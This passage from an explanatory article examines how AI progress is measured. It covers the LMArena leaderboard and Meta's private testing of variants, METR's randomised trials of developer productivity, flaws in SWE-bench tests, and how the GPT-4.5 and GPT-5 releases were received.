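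With this adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of its success. Tone may explain some of the rest, because the adjustment doesn't correct for flattery or enthusiasm. The experimental version may also have given better answers. The adjustment may remove some deserved credit when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information.

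In the same month, Meta and OpenAI each tuned a model to win users' approval, Meta with Llama 4 and OpenAI with GPT-4o. OpenAI put the tuned model into its main product, while Meta put its version on a leaderboard and released a different model.

### Twenty-seven private variants

LMArena lets developers test models anonymously before release. Singh and colleagues, who work at Cohere Labs and several universities, studied how this affects the ranking. Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to LMArena that one of them appeared too rarely, so it had an interest in the outcome.

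The researchers combined records of about two million comparisons with the leaderboard's history for 243 public models from 42 providers. These records omit private tests, so to find those the researchers ran a program that collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each one to identify themselves. The program voted only for ties, and LMArena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.

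They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another 16 private Meta models appeared only on the leaderboard for models that read images. The exact number is uncertain because some attributions rest on one or two replies, and a model can misstate its origin. LMArena's own experimental routers, for instance, identified themselves as ChatGPT. But LMArena confirmed in a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as it had helped many other developers.

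A developer that tests many variants can release the highest-scoring one and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage this gives. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, they estimated it at about 100 points for the best of ten variants. In the revised version, they estimate about 50 points for the best of 20, although a summary box still contains the older figure.

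### The best of ten equal models

Choosing the highest score gives an advantage even when no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model. Each copy's score is its true value plus an error that depends on which votes it receives. After n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring copy should score about 10 points above its true value.

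The advantage grows slowly with the number of copies. The highest score among 27 copies would be about 2.0 standard errors, or 13 points, above the true value. An equally good model entered only once would appear to be 13 points worse and to win 48% of votes against the top-scoring copy.

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard, without telling LMArena, by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals extended roughly 20 points to either side of each score, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not surprising. Two models can therefore have four others ranked between them without differing in quality. The experiment used only two copies, so it doesn't measure how much a developer gains from testing dozens of variants.

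The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena rejected the 100-point figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explained that the simulation had drawn scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and a spread that the researchers chose, and that this spread determined the result. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, based on real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points.

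The estimates differ mainly in what they assume about the variants:

| Estimate | Variants tested | Assumption | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, first version | 10 | Variants differ in quality | about 100 |
| Paper, revised text | 20 | Variants differ in quality | about 50 |
| Paper, appendix | 50 | Identical variants, 3,000 votes each | 17.7 |
| LMArena's simulation | 50 | Identical variants, 3,000 votes each | about 11 |

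The appendix's approximation is somewhat too high. The exact average for the best of 50 normal errors is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. This is close to LMArena's result, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to the best score. For choosing the best of ten variants to add 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, which is large compared with the 38 points between the two Aya candidates.

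LMArena also argued that a developer finding a variant that really is better is not bias, because benchmarks are partly meant to help find the best model. A simple calculation partly supports this. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error from voting is 6.3 points, the top-scoring variant should score about 32 points above the average variant. About 29 of those points would be a real advantage with voters, and only 3 would be luck.

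But even when LMArena's voters really do prefer a variant, that isn't always what a reader of the leaderboard wants to know. If the variants' answers differ mainly in length and tone, testing 27 of them finds the style that voters like best, and a developer with one entry may rank lower with an equally capable model. The voters' preference also doesn't help people who download the model if the developer releases a different variant, as Meta did. Luck alone probably can't explain Maverick's second place, because 13 points would move a model up only a few places if scores are as close together as they were around the Aya models.

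In its first reply to the paper, which Willison quoted, LMArena wrote, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." This had not been true of Maverick a few weeks earlier. Willison was disappointed because he thought LMArena had avoided the paper's most interesting point, that developers who can choose among dozens of private entries have an incentive to game the ranking. The public could also have used the hidden scores to judge how reliably each developer builds good models.

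On access, LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. It said it had published this policy in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. Large companies have more variants to test, so they use private testing more even when every developer is allowed to.

### Learning from the voters' prompts

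Private tests also give developers data, because a developer whose model runs on its own servers sees every prompt that LMArena sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received about 19% and 20% of all such data, and 83 open-weight models together about 30%. LMArena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models because that figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena's own count put the share of open models at 40.9%.

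Past prompts are useful because voters submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The leaderboard is therefore harder to memorise than a fixed test, but not all of its questions are new.

To see how much a developer could gain from training on LMArena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. They had GPT-4o judge each version against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

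| Share of LMArena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown. The objection is fair. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model can become more helpful without knowing more facts. But the result shows how a model could score higher on a measure of preference without improving much elsewhere.

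Singh and colleagues also criticized how LMArena handled old models. LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but they found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Bradley-Terry can rank two models that were never compared directly if they have opponents in common and voters' prompts stay similar. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based on votes from a time when few prompts were in Russian.

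### Rule changes and criticism since 2025

After the Maverick episode, LMArena promised to tighten its rules so that results would be fair and reproducible. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it also promised to state that all developers may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. LMArena said that, for developers who test more than ten models in parallel, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

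New votes reduce the effect of luck because they are independent of the developer's choice. If a model had 2,000 votes before its release and these still count, another 2,000 would halve the expected error from selection. The label does not apply to a developer that tests ten variants or fewer. LMArena also did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish the scores of all tested variants.

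In 2026 the platform is called Arena. According to Contrary Research, voting is still blind, and the company presents the results as a way for organisations to judge models on practical tasks. Other writers have become more careful with such scores. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, treats the score of 1417 as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

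Staff at Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in human ratings, examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. If the 500 votes are typical, a single vote predicts which answer Surge AI's staff would prefer about as well as a coin toss.

Thousands of votes can still reveal even a slight preference, so the ranking as a whole is not random. If a model wins 53% of 3,000 votes against equally rated opponents, its win rate is more than three standard errors above 50%. The votes measure which model's answers people prefer, so whether those answers are correct has to be checked separately.

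## METR's developer trial: felt speed against measured speed

When programmers say that a coding model makes them faster, researchers can check that impression by timing their work. METR, a research organisation that studies how long a task AI models can complete on their own, did this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which developers thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but they had actually needed 19% more time.

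### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, had more than a million lines of code and set high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split larger jobs into pieces of up to two hours. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had already defined the task, they could not give AI the easy jobs or count one job as several.

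On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave them subscriptions and basic training. Developers typically recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the work.

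They completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by the developers' own forecasts they also happened to be slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this with the regression

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. For two tasks with the same forecast, e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. It came to 19%, and METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39%.

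| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers' estimate implies 80 minutes. The evidence that they misjudged the effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the measured result is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect and about 5 from the 20% speed-up the developers estimated. The second figure ignores the uncertainty in their average estimate.

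The slowdown and the developers' misjudgment of their own speed are separate findings. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March of that year. A better model could turn the slowdown into a speed-up without making developers any better at judging how much time they save.

The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But no developer did the same task both ways, so they never saw directly how much time AI had added or saved.

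### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so the five are best treated as suggestions:

- Developers expected too much of AI and may have kept using it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that they needed little help.
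- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code.
- Much of what a developer knows about an old project is not written down, so the model could not use it.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

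The recordings also count against some simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found only three violations in 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned. Inaccurate time reports are an unlikely cause too, because the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports on the same tasks.

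Reduced effort, one of the unresolved explanations, may account for part of the gap between felt and measured speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a task that demands less concentration could easily seem shorter. The easier method could also be worth using even if it takes longer, so the 69% who continued to use Cursor after the trial weren't necessarily wrong about its value.

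### Experience, familiar code and sample size

The trial found little evidence that inexperience with the tools explained the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial, although 93% had used language models. But those with Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and the result barely changed when the researchers excluded up to the first eight AI tasks of each developer.

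Long experience with Cursor may change the result. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of use worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him brings the estimated speedup for very experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long experience helps, but the first developer's result alone would have been weak evidence that the others were slower because they lacked skill with the tool.

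The developers' familiarity with their code is a stronger reason not to generalise. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew well, and they described it as most useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer estimated that it saved him three hours the first time he worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone changes a project. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Both results can be right, because engineers on a set task have less knowledge of their own to draw on than maintainers who have spent years on a project.

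The sample was also small, at 246 tasks. The lower end of the interval is only two points above zero, and the interval widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for the possibility of having recruited different developers. So these tools may have made little difference to such developers. But a true speed-up of 20%, which the developers believed they had experienced, is very hard to reconcile with the data.

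### The follow-up and the developers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR used the same method but paid $50 an hour. METR published the estimates in February 2026.

| Developers | Trial began | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
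|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The change between the first two estimates is somewhat clearer than either result alone. Assuming the estimates are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals, the two are a little over two standard errors apart. But the ten developers who came back were not a random sample of the original sixteen.

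METR called the new data an unreliable signal because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to join a trial that would take AI away for half their tasks, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from it. The lower pay probably made this worse. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

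An example with invented numbers shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, which is 25% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look quicker than it is. Other developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

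METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the real speed-up, and that developers in early 2026 were likely faster with AI than a year before. Its case that the estimates are too low is convincing, but the size of the bias is unknown. METR's belief that the gain has grown also rests partly on conversations with participants, whose sense of their own speed had proved unreliable in the first trial.

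AI changes what people choose to do, which creates a separate problem for other methods. METR (2026) analysed records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and estimated that the tasks would have taken them between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for engineers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because without AI they would have built less or something different.

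METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much time they saved. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. Counting those days as time saved would overstate the saving if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI. Asking about value avoids this error, although the answers are still self-reports.

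### Passing the tests and getting the work accepted

The 2025 slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. But the benchmark only checks whether an edit passes automatic tests. In a real project, a developer submits the edit as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's main code.

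METR (2026) asked four maintainers to make this decision for 296 edits by five AI models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The edits covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, from three of its 12 projects, and nearly all had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which edits came from AI, and asked them to overlook missing tests, which the models had not been told to write.

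The maintainers also judged 47 edits by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its edits accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores were 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

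METR's intervals do not include the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% comes from 47 edits, so its standard error is about 7 points. The adjusted gap would be roughly 18 points if the true baseline were at the low end of its 95% range and 30 points if it were at the high end, so a gap remains across that range.

Maintainers rejected some edits for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of issues that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63 out of 95, and METR describes the progress as mostly an improvement in code quality. Someone who reads and merges such code could notice this improvement even though the benchmark score hardly changed.

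METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their edits after review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the problems. The study therefore measures what the models usually did in one harness, and it includes no model newer than Sonnet 4.5. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this gap shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points if one counts only models that led the benchmark at release.

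### Correct solutions that the tests reject

About two weeks before METR published this study, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported errors of the opposite kind. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable model or person.

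In 35.5% of the audited problems, passing the tests depended on details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One such problem came from a human edit that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The tests covered all three bugs, though the description covered only one.

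The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked out, which a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option called "edit_only" from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the description did not clearly specify. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it checked had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass a flawed problem that another model fails despite reasoning correctly.

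Many of these flaws arise because human developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular edit, after discussions that the model does not see. OpenAI later found similar flaws in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

Automatic tests can be too strict about a function's name and too lenient about everything that a maintainer checks by reading. Suppose a maintainer would accept a share a of a model's edits. If the tests wrongly reject a share r of these and wrongly pass a share w of the others, the benchmark score is

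S = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w.

With invented shares of a = 30%, r = 10% and w = 40%, the score is 27% + 28% = 55%. The strict tests lower it by 3 points by rejecting some work the model did acceptably, while the lenient ones raise it by 28 by passing work that isn't ready to use. The example shows why the two errors can't be expected to cancel. Repairing only the strict tests would raise the score to 58%, further from the 30% that a maintainer would accept.

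METR's maintainers also looked at a few edits that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected an edit for only 1 of 27 issues. This conflicts less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because OpenAI selected the hardest problems and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a particular failed edit deserved to be merged. A result of 1 in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

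### Output at one company

Trials and benchmarks don't show how much more a whole company produces with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used Cursor or Claude Code each month.

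Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, then removes the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests while such colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1 = 1.36. The method is called "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times.

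The main estimate was a 46% increase in output. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. The later gain is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. The tools were not randomly assigned, and two stricter versions of the method gave much smaller average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these versions understate an effect that grows over time.

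A factor of 1.46 would mean that each pull request took about 32% less time if hours and the size of the work had stayed the same, but both increased. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which counts against the idea that developers just split their work to reach the target. The study did not measure whether the additional code was useful. The gain was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least in large, mature projects.

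Much of the added work fell on the people who review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment dropped from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but that figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

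Three major Claude models came out during the study, and He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each had raised output. As a check, they also tested an invented release in August 2025, a month without a new model. It appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did, because AI use was climbing throughout the company. Even with 28 months of records, they could not attribute any part of the gain to a particular model.

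## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: releases received as disappointments

In 2025, journalists, critics and forecasters judged AI progress by two OpenAI releases, GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August, with much less evidence than He and colleagues had. Many people took one or both as a sign that progress was slowing or had stopped. Both models were clearly more capable than GPT-4, but OpenAI and its rivals had released many other models since then, so people's judgments depended on which earlier model they used for comparison.

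### What testers sensed in GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released. Its size is not public, but outside experts quoted by Fortune (2025) guessed that it had 4 or 5 trillion weights. It was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the launch that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks", but said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person.

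In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of early reactions. Admirers spoke of "big model smell", meaning that the model knew more, caught nuances and had better taste in writing. Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, supported the claim about knowledge. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 47% for the reasoning model o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. The claim about taste was harder to check, because these testers knew which model they were using and that it was the largest and most expensive one. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) gives its price as $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o.

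Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had a few days of early access to GPT-4.5. In notes that Willison quoted, he wrote that everything was a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He had the same impression of GPT-4 two years earlier, when he and others at a hackathon struggled to find prompts on which it clearly beat GPT-3.5.

### Karpathy's blind poll

Karpathy then posted five prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and asked readers to vote without knowing which was which. The older model won four of the five rounds. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote in the first three rounds as 56%, 43% and 35%. Willison calls the older model GPT-4o, while Blockchain News calls it GPT-4. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 Reviewed* (2025),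 the prompts were humorous, and Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time.

More voters would make each of these percentages more precise but wouldn't increase the number of prompts. If voters liked the two models equally overall, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four of five rounds 19% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that its own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the type of query. A model that wins the vote on 57% of all prompts would win at most one of five rounds about 11% of the time, so the poll is compatible with OpenAI's figures.

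The poll is still evidence against a large, obvious advantage for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 gave the more popular answer to 90% of such prompts, it would do this badly in only about one in 2,000 polls. The poll can't show whether the voters or the model's admirers had better taste. Mowshowitz agreed with the voters on four of the five pairs, but in three cases he thought both answers were bad. He called the result very disappointing for GPT-4.5.

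Even a major improvement can produce a modest majority in such comparisons. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only about 70 to 30. Karpathy wrote more broadly that the main benchmarks were worn out or too narrow, that impressions suffered from small samples and confirmation bias, and that he didn't really know how good the current models were.

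### GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o and o1

GPT-4.5 has a score of 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's table of models. That is 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o in the table and 12 above the original GPT-4, but 5 below o1, which had come out in December. GPT-4.5 also solved more problems than GPT-4o on a coding benchmark by Paul Gauthier (45% compared with 23.1%), but fewer than the small reasoning model o3-mini (60.4%).

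GPT-4.5 was a large step forward for a model that answers without reasoning first, but a poor choice for someone who could use o1 for less than half the price. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post argued that GPT-4o was the wrong baseline for judging taste, because OpenAI had optimised it for speed, price and benchmarks, and that a comparison with the original GPT-4 would better show what the extra training compute had achieved. Another replied that a large jump from the original GPT-4 would also be noticeable, and that GPT-4.5 was evidence of a slowdown.

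Two well-known forecasters partly agreed with the second reader. Eli Lifland said that he now expected very advanced AI later than before, if his first assessment held up. He found GPT-4.5 not much better than GPT-4o, particularly at coding, though it cost 15 times as much. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date to 2028. He attributed this mostly to another argument, but thought the apparent slowdown in gains from pre-training had also influenced him.

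### GPT-5's first day

Expectations for GPT-5 were much higher. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that Altman promised even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence. The model had also taken longer than OpenAI first expected, and its name encouraged comparisons with GPT-4, which had astonished many people in 2023.

GPT-5 was a collection of models, with a router that chose between a fast one and a slower one that reasoned before answering. After the launch on 7 August, users posted examples of it making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. The next day Altman said, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that the router had been out of order for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to show users which model was answering.

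OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT without warning. In the same post, Altman said that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, whose manner many of them missed. The launch presentation added to the ridicule because the bars in some charts did not match their printed values. These errors made OpenAI look careless but did not affect the model's abilities.

The router fault did more to affect people's judgement of the model because the fast version was, as Axios found, much less of an advance than the reasoning one. Users who saw only the fast version had good reason to be unimpressed. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* describes a test of the two fast models. A slight majority of the people who posted their results online preferred GPT-5. These people chose to take part and to post their results, so the result is only a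 rough indication, but it is consistent with a small difference between the two models.

Within two weeks of GPT-5's launch, the press was drawing conclusions about the whole field. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI did not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

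### Old benchmarks and new ones

GPT-5's results were good but rarely far ahead of its rivals'. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that, on independent tests, the model scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and improved on difficult mathematics roughly in line with the trend. It narrowly took first place on LMArena.

Showing that progress had slowed also requires comparing these gains with earlier ones. The journalist Garrison Lovely asked the New Scientist writer which benchmarks had shown a smaller gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The writer named two, Lovely reports in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored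 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

These tests had too little room left to show another gain as large as GPT-4's. GPT-4 had already gained 67 points on HumanEval, which left at most 33 for later models. GPT-5 gained 26 of those, removing about four fifths of the remaining errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test, most of the gain came after GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

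Epoch AI compared the two steps using different benchmarks for each, choosing tests that people had cited widely in the period before the new model and that the earlier model had struggled with. Both steps were dramatic by this method. But a test on which the old model did badly leaves room for a large gain, so the method would probably have found impressive gains even if progress had slowed somewhat. Epoch AI calls the approach naive and says it was trying to capture progress as people perceived it. It had to use later versions of GPT-4 for three of the tests, which made the second step look smaller than it was.

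The time horizon is a fairer measure because it covers all three models. It is METR's estimate of how long a task, in skilled-human time, a model can complete half the time. According to Epoch AI, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely took similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, though he noted that the second step had taken five months less. Allowing for the time removes the slowdown:

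- GPT-3 to GPT-4: log₂ 36 = 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months
- GPT-4 to GPT-5: log₂ 25 = 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months

The difference between 6.6 and 6.2 months is too small to be meaningful. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range from 1 hour to 4.5 hours. A horizon of 1 hour would correspond to a doubling every 8.4 months, and a horizon of 4.5 hours to a doubling every 5.2 months. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate slowdown or a moderate acceleration, but not with a halt.

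### A lead of 24 points or of 2

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI. Its lead over earlier OpenAI models in Epoch AI's table ranges from 2 to 24 points, depending on the baseline. Dividing each lead by the time between the releases gives a rate of improvement.

| Compared with | Released | ECI | GPT-5's lead | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 24.2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 17 |
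| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 2.0 | 12 |

The largest lead is twelve times the smallest, but the highest rate is only about twice the lowest. Someone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 could therefore see a much larger step than someone who had used o3-pro that summer, even though the rates of progress were similar. The last two rates are also very uncertain. GPT-5's confidence interval runs from 147.3 to 156.3 and o3-pro's from 145.4 to 155.2, so their scores on the index are barely distinguishable.

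OpenAI had delivered 22 of the 24 points under other names before it released GPT-5. Lovely thinks the name GPT-5 would have seemed better deserved if OpenAI had given it to o3, which it announced in December 2024. Wildeford would have given the name to o1. Either choice would have changed how people received the August model without changing any model's ability.

Competition also made the steps look smaller. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, so people compared it with much older technology. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. If the frontier rises by 12 points a year, a release every seven weeks brings a jump of only 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in one model's score.

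### Marcus's case and Lovely's reply

Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" on the day it came out. After GPT-5 was released, Axios quoted him as saying that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling" would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He has long argued that the gains from more data and computing power are not a law of nature and could run out.

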